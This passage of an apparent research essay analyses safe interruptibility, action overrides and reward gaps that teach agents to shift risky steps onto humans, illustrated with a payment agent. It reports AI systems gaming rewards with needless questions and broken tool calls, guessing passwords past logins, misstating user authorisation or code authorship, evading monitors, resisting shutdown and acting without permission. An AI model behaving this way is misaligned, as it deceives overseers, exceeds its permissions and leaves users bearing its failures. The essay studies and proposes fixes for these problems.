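where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For the value of the next situation, Q-learning uses the best action available there, whatever the robot went on to do. Sarsa uses the action that the robot carried out, even if the human imposed it. Once the robot is outside, Q-learning therefore uses 1, the value of carrying a box, while Sarsa averages 1 and 0 to get 0.5. Leaving γ aside, only Q-learning's figure beats the 0.6 for staying indoors.

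Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. They repaired Sarsa with a small change to its update, which now uses an action sampled from the agent's own policy instead of the action carried out. They proved a weaker result for an idealised agent that could learn to act well in any computable, deterministic world. Nobody could build this agent, but it is a counterexample to the idea that a highly capable agent must resist interruption.

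The guarantee for Q-learning requires the button to fail at random, though less and less often as training goes on. The robot can learn the value of carrying boxes only if it sometimes gets to finish the job. For the payment agent, this would mean letting some false bank details through, which a developer should do only on a test copy of the payment site. Deleting the interrupted sessions instead can also bias what the agent learns.

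Orseau and Armstrong leave open how to handle interruptions that an agent can predict, such as a shutdown every night at 2 a.m. In these cases, the agent should prepare for the interruption without resisting it. The login at step 4 is also predictable, because the human takes over in every payment. A well-prepared agent would have checked the account by then, or at least told her that the account was new.

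### The policy an agent has and the behaviour people see

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the theory to any change in an agent's actions, whether it comes from a human or a damaged motor. (RL is reinforcement learning, or training from rewards.) The standard model of such training, a Markov decision process, consists of the possible situations and actions, the probabilities of moving from one situation to another, the rewards and γ. Their *modified-action Markov decision process* adds a function that can change the agent's actions:

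- The **virtual policy**, π, is the policy the agent has. It gives the probability of each action if nobody intervenes.
- The **empirical policy**, π̇, gives the probability of each action after any overrides.
- The **action selection function**, P_A, turns the first into the second: π̇(a | s) = P_A(a | π, s).

Suppose the agent confirms payments itself at step 4 while the clerk watches. Its virtual policy, which is what it would do if left alone, corrects 2% of false details, as in an earlier example. The clerk catches 30% of the errors it would let through, so the empirical policy corrects 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.3 = 0.314, or about 31%. Judging the agent by the executed actions would overstate its correction rate by a factor of about 16.

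### What each algorithm takes into account

Without overrides, the usual objectives in reinforcement learning all lead to the same best policy. Langlois and Everitt proved that the objectives can lead to different policies when something changes the agent's actions.

**Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa** learn the policy that would be best without overrides. Like the repaired Sarsa above, Virtual Sarsa uses the agent's own choice for the next step.

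**Empirical Sarsa** uses the next action that was carried out. It accounts for overrides at later steps but ignores overrides of the action it is choosing now. It therefore avoids situations where overrides would reduce its reward.

**Direct reward maximisation** compares whole policies by the total reward they earn. It takes overrides fully into account, including how the agent's own choices trigger them. One example is evolution strategies, which try many slightly different policies and move towards the ones that score best.

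In the payment session, Empirical Sarsa would value the situation after the unchecked entry at 0.3 with this clerk and at 1 with a perfect reviewer. An agent trained this way with the perfect reviewer has no reason to check. Q-learning would value the situation at 1 with either reviewer, because it calculates the value as if the agent will take the best action there, which is to correct the account. A Q-learning agent that can recognise false details therefore learns to correct them itself instead of relying on the human.

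### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt tested four algorithms on two small grid games. In Off-Switch, the agent must reach a goal but may have to pass a square where a supervisor permanently stops it half the time. It can first press a button that disables the off switch. In Whisky-Gold, a bottle of whisky stands on the direct route to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but random moves then replace 90% of the agent's choices, which makes the goal harder to reach.

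| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

A good agent would leave both the switch and the whisky alone, but none of the four agents did. The results are fairly clear, although individual runs of Virtual Sarsa alternated between strategies in Off-Switch, probably because of a training setting.

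The results in both columns arise because the supervisor and the whisky each change the agent's actions after it has chosen them. An algorithm that ignores such changes has no reason to disable the switch, but it also can't learn that whisky will spoil its later moves. An algorithm that takes them into account avoids both the supervisor's interruptions and the whisky, because the reward doesn't distinguish legitimate supervision from damage. In a third environment, direct reward maximisation produced an agent that behaved well only when its supervisor was testing it.

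A developer can get the right behaviour in both games by choosing which action Q-learning receives. When the supervisor changes the agent's action, the developer can give Q-learning the action that was carried out, and it ignores the change. When the whisky changes the action, the developer can give Q-learning the action that the agent chose. The change then becomes part of how the environment responds, and the agent learns to plan for it.

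A similar problem could arise on the payment form if the browser's autofill sometimes replaces the account number the agent typed with an old one. The agent should learn to expect this and recheck the field, but it should not learn to work around the clerk when she changes the number. The intended and executed actions differ in both cases, so the harness has to save both actions, along with who or what made the change. The developer needs the intended action to teach the agent about autofill, and the executed action to train it as if the clerk's overrides didn't exist.

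An override can count as part of the environment only if it depends on what the agent would do in the current situation. If a reviewer blocks a payment because the same agent failed a test last week, the override doesn't qualify, because it depends on how the agent behaved in a different situation.

### Where does the training of language-model agents fall?

Most training of language-model agents on outcome rewards uses policy gradients, not Q-learning. Orseau and Armstrong said it was unclear whether methods of this kind could easily be made safely interruptible. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) gives the objective for REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method:

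best weights = the weights that maximise the average of R(x, y)

Here x is a task, y is the model's response and R is the reward. If people override the agent during the task, R is the final score including the effect of their overrides, and the objective does not remove that effect. This suggests that outcome-reward training should be grouped with direct reward maximisation. It should favour any behaviour that raises the final score, which could include relying on a human who fixes mistakes or, if the agent ever tries it, avoiding a human whose overrides lower the score. This is an inference from the objective, not an experimental result.

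When the human's steps are masked in training, an override can still affect what the agent learns, because the agent's earlier steps share the final score. *Beyond Passive Critical Thinking* (2025), which trains models to ask for missing information, masks the user's replies. Training with a mask is closer to Empirical Sarsa, which ignores the override itself but accounts for its effect on earlier choices.

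Policy gradient methods also can't solve this as Q-learning does, by training on the executed action. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares ways of training an agent when safety software replaces its unsafe actions. Training on the replacement action made performance worse. This was especially clear with PPO, which assumes that its data come from the agent's current policy.

An extra test by Langlois and Everitt shows that a policy gradient can fail to maximise reward when something changes its actions. The environment favoured whichever of three actions the policy made least likely. REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm, behaved differently from every other algorithm and earned an average reward of −0.54, compared with 0.55 for the evolution strategy. Human reviewers don't override agents in that way.

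An agent also can't learn from overrides that never occur in training, and many training runs involve no humans. It may still resist overrides later. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses an argument by Krakovna and Kramar, who assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. They show that, under this assumption, the agent can meet new situations in which most of those goals favour avoiding shutdown. Their conclusion depends heavily on the assumption, and training may make some goals much more likely than others.

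No published experiment seems to train a language-model agent under human overrides and then measure whether it avoids or relies on them. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes fairly close. It adapts for language models the set of games that includes Off-Switch and Whisky-Gold, reports that reinforcement learning did not correct the models' failures, and suggests that better credit assignment alone may not be enough. But its conclusion is about flawed rewards in general and doesn't isolate the effect of overrides.

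Other work measures how finished models respond when someone tells them to stop. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recorded coding sessions and gave seven models a way to verify that the requests were genuine. Average non-compliance across the models ranged from 0.8% to 3.6% on the three sets of tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate for a single model, 11.7%, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on every set.

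Some models verified the request and carried on anyway. In sessions recorded from real developers, the model put finishing the task first in about a quarter of the non-compliant responses. Training that rewards only finished tasks could produce this behaviour, but the experiment doesn't test the cause. It also doesn't test whether an agent would prevent someone from making the request, the equivalent of disabling the off switch.

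### The dilemma over penalties

If an agent isn't penalised when a human intervenes, it can learn to rely on the human. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) analyses a related problem in machines with a safety filter that replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Several unsafe actions can lead to the same safe action and earn the same reward, so the agent can't learn from the reward which was worse. The paper calls this *action aliasing*. Similarly, a perfect reviewer turns a false account number and a mistyped one into the same correct payment, and both score 1.

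Even a small penalty for checking can then teach the agent to stop checking. Suppose the extra steps needed to look up the supplier's usual account lower the agent's score by 0.2, so a checked payment scores 0.8. When the details are false, an unchecked entry scores 0.3 on average with this clerk and 0.9 with a reviewer who catches 90% of errors. The agent therefore learns to check if it trains with the clerk and to skip the check if it trains with the better reviewer.

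The common remedy is to penalise the agent when someone or something has to correct it. This gave the highest rewards and the fewest interventions in the experiments on a simulated pendulum and drone in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Markgraf and colleagues cite evidence that a penalty proportional to the size of the correction often works better than a fixed one. A proportional penalty would work badly for bank details, because correcting a single wrong digit is a small change, but the error can send $10,000 to a stranger.

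These results may not carry over to human reviewers. The safety software checked every action against limits it could prove were safe, so the agent could avoid the penalty only by choosing safe actions. An agent with a human reviewer may also be able to avoid the penalty by making its mistakes harder to notice.

The request at step 3 shows how this could happen. In an earlier example, the clerk caught 30% of false details when there was no warning that the account was new and 60% when there was one. The agent should therefore learn to include the warning. The table gives the agent's average score on unchecked false details if a successful payment earns 1, a loss earns 0 and each correction carries a penalty.

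| Penalty for each correction | Without the warning | With the warning | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.6 | Warning her |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.3 | Warning her |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| 1.5 | −0.15 | −0.3 | Keeping quiet |
| 0.5, if undetected losses count as successes | 0.85 | 0.7 | Keeping quiet |

With the penalty of 1 considered earlier, the agent gains nothing when she catches the mistake, so it has no reason to help her notice it. With a larger penalty, the agent scores worse when she catches the mistake than when she misses it. A penalty of 0.5 works better here because it lowers the score for leaving errors to the better reviewer from 0.9 to 0.45, well below the 0.8 for checking, and still rewards the agent for warning her.

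The last row shows that this solution depends on when the developer trains on the session. If training happens before the supplier complains, the lost payment counts as a success, and even a small penalty teaches the agent to keep quiet.

There is evidence that agents can learn to evade oversight in this way. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that a model learned to evade a monitor because it was penalised whenever the monitor flagged it. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier case in which an agent learned to fool a filter meant to block its dangerous actions. Neither the monitor nor the filter was human, and a person might be easier or harder to fool.

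Some developers avoid a blanket penalty by scoring each request for help on whether the agent needed it. *Beyond Passive Critical Thinking* gives the model +0.5 for asking when a question lacks necessary information and −0.5 for asking when it doesn't. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives +0.3 for a question about a real obstacle in the task and −0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. It also puts a condition on the final reward so that the agent can't do well by never asking.

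Both schemes depend on knowing in advance which requests for help are necessary. A developer could know this for the payment agent by planting false details in test invoices, but with real invoices nobody knows which details are false when the agent asks.

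## Do agents learn to pass risky steps to humans?

Training can teach an agent to hand risky steps to a human because its score doesn't suffer when the human gets them wrong. *Blame shifting* means passing a step to a human because the result will be attributed to the human, not because the human will do it better. In the clearest documented case of something similar, Cursor's coding model learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits.

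### Why handing off can pay

Suppose a successful step earns the agent +1 and a failed one costs it 1, except that training ignores a failure if a human carried out the step. The step succeeds with probability p whoever does it. The agent's average scores are then

acting: p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

handing off: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Handing off a step scores higher than attempting it by p − (2p − 1) = 1 − p, the probability of failure. The agent therefore gains by handing off any step that isn't certain to succeed, even though the human is no better at it.

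| Chance of success | Agent acts | Agent hands off | Gain from handing off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The last row fits the payment form with the false details, if the agent is no better than the clerk at noticing them. The agent gains most by passing on the riskiest steps, so an agent that learns to do this will look prudent. It will pay routine invoices itself and ask for help with the doubtful ones, much as a well-trained agent would.

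A plain outcome reward doesn't have this gap, because it penalizes the agent for the human's mistakes too. A developer who thinks this is unfair might create the gap by using the log to remove every failure that a human executed. The agent then gets no penalty when its request for help ends badly. HABC, the robotics method that doesn't label the robot's steps before a takeover, has a similar gap.

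People are rarely exactly as good as the agent. If the human succeeds with probability q, handing off scores q, and its lead over acting is

q − (2p − 1) = 2(q − p) + (1 − q)

The first part is the real benefit of involving her, which is negative if she is worse at the step than the agent. The second part comes from failures that the agent is no longer penalized for.

Suppose the payment agent is already logged in, so it can confirm the payment itself or ask the clerk to do it. As before, new bank details announced by e-mail have a 1 in 20 chance of being false. If the agent confirms without checking, p is 0.95. If the clerk confirms, she catches 30% of false details, so q is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.965. The agent could also look up the supplier's usual account first, which makes success certain. Suppose this quick lookup lowers the agent's score by 0.05, less than the 0.2 in the earlier example.

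| What the agent does | Chance of success | Score if every failure counts | Score if the human's failures don't count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms without checking | 95% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Asks the clerk to confirm | 96.5% | 0.93 | 0.965 |
| Checks, then confirms | 100% | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If every failure counts against the agent, it does best by checking, and the company loses no payments. With the gap, errors the clerk misses don't count against the agent, so it does best by asking her, and the company loses 3.5% of these payments. Asking her then scores 0.065 higher than confirming without checking, with 0.03 coming from the errors she catches and 0.035 from the errors she misses.

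Because of this gap, the agent can score higher by handing off to a human who is worse than it is. Acting unchecked scores 0.90, so handing off scores higher whenever the human succeeds more than 90% of the time, even though the agent alone would succeed 95% of the time.

These differences are small compared with the luck involved in a single payment, so one company would need hundreds of payments to notice that asking the clerk scores slightly better than checking. A developer who trains on many customers' sessions has far more data, so training could respond to a difference that no single customer would notice.

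### Composer's clarifying questions

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 company post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its own coding model, Composer, on the reactions of real users. Cursor uses real users because programmers are much harder to simulate than their computers. In each round, Cursor turns users' responses to the current version into rewards, updates the weights, tests the new version and releases it. A round takes about five hours.

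In a comparison using Composer 1.5, the method increased the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

It also had an unwanted effect. At one point, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of its reward came from the edits it made. Jackson and colleagues explain that it "wouldn't get punished for code it didn't write". Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a sensible reward would at some point discourage further questions. The post says that "the incentive never reverses" because of a quirk in the reward function, and the editing rate would have fallen steeply if nobody had stepped in. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the behaviour.

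The simple model above has the same property. The gain from handing off, 1 − p, shrinks as steps get safer but never becomes negative, so an agent that fully followed this incentive would act only when certain to succeed.

This behaviour can be hard to recognise in a single session. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that blocks payments when the bank details on an invoice don't match the supplier's usual ones. The edit is risky because it could also block genuine payments. Composer might ask whether to block every mismatch or only large payments. That question is useful if the programmer hasn't thought about it, but the same question only delays the edit if her request already said "every mismatch".

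A clarifying question is a hand-off because it asks a human for a decision, but it doesn't fit the formula exactly. After the programmer answers, Composer may still write the code and be penalized for it, or the programmer may write it herself or give up. Jackson and colleagues don't report how often each happened.

### Broken tool calls

The same post describes a second gap, which didn't involve handing anything to a person. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded training examples in which a tool call was invalid. Composer learned to avoid the negative reward by making an invalid call on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by including invalid calls as negative examples.

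A discarded example earns neither reward nor penalty, so a broken call scores 0. With the +1 and −1 scoring used above, a real attempt has an expected score of 2p − 1. This is below 0, and so worse than a broken call, only when the attempt is more likely to fail than to succeed. This matches the behaviour that Cursor saw.

The post doesn't explain how Composer could learn from examples that Cursor had discarded. A discarded example produces no update, so training can't have strengthened the broken calls directly. Instead, training probably penalised valid calls on hard tasks. Since the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1, making valid calls less likely leaves more probability for other outputs, including broken calls. Something similar could happen to a payment agent if its developer dropped every session in which a human took over. Training would still penalise acting alone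 when the agent failed unaided, so the agent could request takeovers more often even though no update rewarded a request.

### What Cursor's evidence supports

The Composer post is good evidence that this problem can occur in a commercial product. Cursor saw the behaviour in a model that people were using, connected it to a specific feature of the reward, and found that the editing rate stabilised after it changed that feature. That result is some evidence that the reward was the cause, though Cursor doesn't describe a controlled comparison in which only the reward differed.

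Jackson and colleagues chart the editing rate in their post but don't state in the text how far it fell. They don't describe the quirk or the new reward function, so other developers can't check for the same problem. They also don't report how many of the questions were unnecessary or whether users completed fewer tasks.

The post describes Composer as "recognizing" that it would escape punishment, but includes none of the model's reasoning. Training can produce this behaviour even if the model doesn't represent the reward at all. If risky edits often lower the score and questions don't, updates will make questions more likely in risky situations.

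Composer therefore learned to avoid penalties through a gap in the reward, which meets only part of the definition of blame shifting. It passed steps to users because it would not be penalized for them, but nothing in Cursor's account suggests that the model aimed to make users look at fault, or that the training system assigned them any blame. The broken tool calls support this reading, since the model used a gap in much the same way when there was no person to blame.

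A user may not care about the difference. If she writes the risky code after Composer has put it off, the version history will list her as its author, and her colleagues will ask her about it when it fails.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is less likely to succeed when a model trains on real users, because people trying to finish their work are harder to satisfy than a benchmark. This is partly true, since a user who gets three needless questions may well complain. But Cursor had to change the reward after monitoring revealed the problem, so users' reactions alone evidently hadn't corrected it. A clerk who gets a reasonable-sounding request to confirm a payment is even less likely to object.

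Cursor expects Composer's tasks to become longer, with users returning every few hours to judge a complete result instead of a single edit. That could close the gap, because a user who finds the job unfinished will be dissatisfied whether the agent made a bad edit or no edit. It could also make the causes of a bad result harder to separate, as with any outcome reward.

### Gaps that teach agents not to ask

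Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports a reward gap that worked in the opposite direction. A small fraction of the training tasks that required the model to operate a computer began at a login screen without supplying a password. Training favoured attempts in which the model guessed common passwords or found another way past the login.

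If an agent gets no reward for stopping at the login and no penalty for a wrong guess, it has an incentive to guess, even if guessing rarely works. An agent trained this way might never hand off to the human at step 3 of the payment session, because it would try to get into the account itself.

The behaviour also appeared outside the faulty tasks. Anthropic built a test from other computer environments that hadn't had this problem in training, and all of its production models tried to guess the login details in every run. Since the earlier models also did this, it's hard to tell how much the latest training run contributed. Anthropic then audited all its computer-use environments and found that about half either rewarded some kind of cheating or made it possible. It has temporarily removed those environments from future training.

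Agents in real use have also gone ahead when they should have stopped. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic gives few details, partly to protect the organisations involved, and describes the impact as minimal. In the payment session, the equivalent would be the agent clicking Confirm without asking anyone.

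So trained agents don't have a general tendency to push work onto people. Composer asked too often because its reward had no penalty for leaving edits unmade. The Claude models had an incentive to keep going because their reward had no penalty for getting past a login without permission. A developer who sees an agent make one of these errors can't rule out the other. If the reward had both gaps, the same agent could guess its way through a login and then ask the clerk to approve a payment it hadn't checked.

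### False claims about what a human did

An agent can also move responsibility to a human without giving her anything to do, by misstating what she said or did. Anthropic has reported two examples of this:

- Monitoring of Claude Fable 5.1 inside Anthropic found rare cases in which the model overstated what a user had authorised.
- Anthropic's earlier system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes an attempt to pass off code written by the model as a human's to avoid a second review.

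Neither example looks like an attempt to make someone take the blame. Anthropic describes the Fable 5.1 cases as aimed at completing the user's task, and in the Mythos 5 case the false authorship would have removed an obstacle to finishing the task. Rewarding finished tasks could encourage this behavior, but both reports come from observing how people used the models, so they can't establish the cause.

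The record can still end up the same as if the agent had shifted blame. In the payment log, the approver field would be set to "human" for a payment that the clerk never approved. If the money then went to a fraudster, an auditor would investigate her first. False authorship causes the same problem, because whoever next investigates a fault would ask a programmer to explain code she didn't write.

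These cases also differ from cases where a model honestly confuses its own words with the user's, although the two can look identical in a log. To tell them apart, an investigator would need evidence of which words the model attributed to the user, and the model's written reasoning doesn't always provide that.

The Fable 5.1 cases belong to a group of workarounds that occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This figure covers only what the monitoring detected. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduced the model's successor in November, so the rate for current models may differ.

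### Could written norms have the same effect?

An agent might favour hand-offs even if its reward had no gap, because its developer has taught it that harm it causes directly is worse than harm that results from somebody else's choice. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, for example, tells Claude to hold direct harms to a higher standard than harms that occur through the free actions of a third party. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, has encouraged hand-offs for a different reason. Its 2025 guidance was that a model acting in the real world should usually ask for confirmation if it can't resolve an uncertainty, to avoid unintended side effects.

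There are good reasons to distinguish direct from facilitated harm. The distinction follows ordinary moral and legal judgment, including the rule on intervening acts in *R v Kennedy*. It also keeps a model useful, because a model that treated everything its users might later do as its own act would have to refuse to explain how bank transfers work, since some of the people who ask are fraudsters. And the person who makes the final choice may have information the model lacks, and has a chance to stop.

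The risk is that the norm works like a partial version of the reward gap. Suppose the agent gives a failure full weight when it acts itself, but only a fraction w of that weight when a human acts. With equal chances of success, handing off scores p − w(1 − p), and its lead over acting is

(1 − w) × (1 − p)

The lead is 1 − p when w is 0, as in the original calculation, and zero when w is 1. When w is between 0 and 1, the agent still prefers to hand off a step even if the human would do it no better than it would.

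A moderate discount may do little harm when the agent has a good alternative. In the payment example with the quick lookup, setting w to 0.5 gives a hand-off a score of 0.965 − 0.5 × 0.035 = 0.9475, just below the 0.95 for checking, so the agent would still check. If the lookup lowered the score by 0.06 instead of 0.05, the agent would ask the clerk.

On a careful reading, the norm does not excuse the payment agent. It covers harm through another person's *free* action, and the clerk didn't knowingly choose to pay a new account. The agent's unchecked entry at step 2 was also its own direct act, regardless of what the clerk did afterwards.

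Other parts of Claude's constitution support this. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) quotes lines that rule out "secretly withholding full effort" and "attempting to deceive or manipulate your principal hierarchy", meaning the people and companies whose instructions Claude follows. An agent that skipped an easy check and passed the payment to the clerk to avoid responsibility would arguably break the first rule, and one that deliberately left out the warning about the account would break the second.

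But a model may learn a norm without all its conditions. It is easy to tell from a transcript whether a human clicked the button, but often hard to tell whether she understood what she was approving. Training could therefore teach the model to treat any human click as reducing its own responsibility. Testing this hypothesis would require comparing models trained with and without the norm on tasks where the reward counts every failure.

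Simulations by Lynch and colleagues give some idea of how models behave when a task seems harmful. In some cases, models coached humans to disclose confidential information, which left the disclosure itself to a person. That resembles facilitated harm, but it doesn't show that a norm caused the behaviour. The cases also can't show how common such behaviour is, because the researchers were searching for failures.

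Their other results suggest that models don't strongly prefer to leave the final act to people. In one simulation, an AI company was about to run an experiment that raised concerns about a model's welfare. The models could have left the decision to the staff, but Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 19 of 20 runs, and nine of the other eleven models did so in at least a quarter of theirs.

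Another simulation shows why a human's guilt shouldn't clear the agent of responsibility. The founder of a failing company had paid himself $35,000 and was sending investors a misleading figure for the money left to distribute. GPT-5.5 sent the notices to 11 investors, drafted a reply that left out the payment, and removed the payment from a company file at his request. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes. Lynch and colleagues say the founder was clearly the harmful actor but still fault the model because it had enough information to recognise the problem and stop. By the same reasoning, a payment agent that had good evidence of fraud would remain responsible for its own part even if the clerk knowingly clicked Confirm.

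## How can a justified hand-off be told from blame shifting?

An agent may have good reasons to hand off many steps. The human may know more, as when the clerk remembers the supplier's usual account, or may have authority that the agent lacks, such as the right to release a payment. Some decisions also belong to a person even if the agent could make them well. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether AI assistants leave important life decisions, such as quitting a job, to users who ask the assistant to decide for them.

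Models also differ in how readily they hand off, for reasons unrelated to blame. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on predictions such as whether a lender would approve a loan. Each model was given a hint with a stated accuracy, made its prediction, and chose whether to act on it or hand the case to a human. The estimated accuracy at which a model would hand off half its cases was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For two other models the estimate was above 100%, which means they would hand off most cases even if they were certain to be right. A payment agent that asks a human about 60% of its invoices may therefore be running on a cautious model rather than shifting blame.

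### Changing only who pays for a failure

A better test keeps the task and the human's skill fixed and changes only whether the human's failures count against the agent. If the agent hands off steps based on who would do them better, its hand-off rate should stay the same. A higher rate when the human's failures don't count against the agent would suggest blame shifting.

A developer could run this test on a copy of the payment site, using invoices that announce new bank details, 1 in 20 of them false. A simple program plays the human and catches a fixed share of the false details, 30% like the clerk or 90% like the better reviewer. The developer trains copies of the same model with each simulated human under each of two rewards, one that counts every failure and one that ignores failures the human executed. As before, the agent can look up the supplier's usual account instead of handing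 off, which lowers its score by 0.05. The table shows which choice earns the agent more.

| | Clerk who catches 30% | Reviewer who catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Every failure counts | Look up the account (0.95, against 0.93 for handing off) | Hand off (0.99, against 0.95 for looking it up) |
| The human's failures don't count | Hand off (0.965 against 0.95) | Hand off (0.995 against 0.95) |

When the reward counts every failure, the agent hands off to the reviewer but not to the clerk, which is justified. When the reward stops counting the clerk's failures, the agent starts handing off to her too, although she is no better at the job than before, and that change is the sign of blame shifting. A test with only the reviewer would not reveal this, because handing off to the reviewer earns more under both rewards.

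After training, the developer should test all the copies on the same new invoices. About 200 per copy would usually be enough to distinguish a 10% hand-off rate from a 20% one. The developer should also repeat the training several times, since two runs with the same reward can produce different habits.

Researchers could also test a finished model by changing its instructions about who is responsible for payments. One version would say that the accounts team is responsible for any payment it confirms, and the other that the agent is responsible for every payment. Both versions should say that either party may confirm payments, because the model might otherwise take the first to mean that confirming them is the accounts team's job.

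### Has anyone run the test?

In *Shifting the Blame*, the economists Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) ran a similar experiment with students in Zurich, in groups of four. The first player could give everyone 5 points each, or give himself and a second player 9 each and the other two 1 each. He could also let the second player choose between these splits. The second player had the same stake in the result and no special knowledge, so the first player had no practical reason to delegate.

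Among first players, 17% delegated the choice when nobody could punish it, and 56% did when one of the two losing players could pay a point to take away up to seven points from the others. Delegating also reduced the punishment. A first player who chose the unfair split himself lost 4.27 points on average, but only 1.31 if he delegated and the second player chose it. In a version with ten rounds, delegation rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second, which suggests that people learned it from the results, much as an agent might in training. The main comparison had only about 35 first players on each side, and it changed whether anyone could punish, whereas the test for agents would change only who is penalized.

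Nobody seems to have published such a test on AI agents. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied the cost of an error relative to the human's time, but not who bore it. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), agents made risky choices with a partner and then divided the credit or blame. They claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures, by 0.031 on average, compared with 0.081 for people. This mild self-serving bias in judging results afterwards doesn't show that agents hand off steps to avoid blame. The closest thing to such a test is Jackson and colleagues' change to Composer's reward, which they don't present as a controlled test.

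### Repairing the reward

The developer can remove the incentive by counting every failure against the agent, whoever executed the step, and subtracting a penalty *c* for the human's time. If *p* and *q* are again the agent's and the human's chances of success, acting still scores 2p − 1, and handing off now scores 2q − 1 − c.

Handing off then pays only if 2(q − p) > c.

Suppose *c* is 0.05. The clerk succeeds 96.5% of the time, and an agent that confirms without checking succeeds 95% of the time. Asking the clerk therefore gains only 2 × 0.015 = 0.03, which is less than *c*, so the agent shouldn't ask her. The reviewer succeeds 99.5% of the time, so asking her gains 0.09 and is better than confirming without checking. But the agent should look up the account instead, because that scores 0.95 and asking the reviewer scores 0.99 − 0.05 = 0.94.

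A *c* of 0.05 is high for a $10,000 payment. Success and failure differ by 2 points, so 0.05 corresponds to $250, far more than a few minutes of the clerk's time is worth. If her time costs $5, *c* is 0.001 and the agent should ask her before it confirms an unchecked payment, since she saves $150 on average. The true cost is probably between $5 and $250, because each request also leaves her with less attention for later ones.

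The repaired reward also gives the agent more reason to be open with her. In an earlier example, telling her that the account was new raised her catch rate from 30% to 60%. Under the repaired reward, that improvement adds 0.03 to the score for handing off, twice as much as when her failures don't count.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives an equivalent rule for a small model that can pass its work to a stronger one. At the end of the task, the small model should hand over if its chance of success is below q − γ/L, where γ is the cost of handing over and L is the cost of an error. Setting γ to *c* and L to 2 gives the rule above. Earlier in the task, the threshold also depends on the cost of the remaining work and on what the model might learn by continuing.

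The repair has two main limits:

- **Someone has to estimate *q*.** Real outcomes would reflect the human's skill automatically, but many training runs use a simulated human, and the developer has to decide how careful to make her. With only ten sessions on record, the clerk's catch rate was uncertain enough that asking her could be worth anything from 0.007 to 0.065. Her skill may also depend on what the agent sends her. In a user study in *Too Much of the Same* (2026), people who received mostly one kind of case became less accurate on that kind.
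- **The agent pays for the human's mistakes.** If it gives a clear warning and she confirms anyway, it gets the same score as if it had hidden the problem. Over many sessions the warning still pays, but the noise slows learning. The agent may also learn to avoid a careless human when the decision is hers to make. The formula should therefore apply only to steps that either party may take, and the harness should enforce the rest.

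### Training agents to defer and to ask

In research on *learning to defer*, a model learns to either make a prediction or pass the case to an expert. According to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), an influential 2020 paper by Mozannar and Sontag treated this as one problem with two parts, a predictor and a "rejector" that decides which cases to pass on. ReHAC (2024) applied a similar idea to language-model agents by training a policy to choose when a human should step in.

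DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tried to improve their models' choices about when to ask a human. They counted an error as four times as bad as asking, so a model should ask whenever its accuracy is below 75%, assuming the human is always right.

| Help given to the model | Qwen3.5-9B, correct choices | GPT-5-mini, correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
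| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training worked better. After DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned the Qwen model on worked examples that compared the expected costs, it made only one error, on a case where the costs were equal. It also succeeded on film recommendations, which weren't in its training data. But every test case included a hint that stated the accuracy. Without the hint, the model invented accuracy figures and chose correctly about 84% of the time.

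A payment agent gets no such hint, so it has to estimate its own chance of success. The eight models were poor at this. Their average estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%, while their real accuracy was 75% to 80%. Shaikh proves that the size of the error in this estimate limits the loss from a bad decision to continue or hand over, and concludes that improving the estimate matters more than refining the decision rule.

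Learning to ask can also help agents finish harder tasks. Wang, He and Lu (2026), in *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, trained a Minecraft-playing agent to consult a human expert. Its success rate rose by 32% on normal tasks and by nearly 70% on very difficult ones, with little human involvement.

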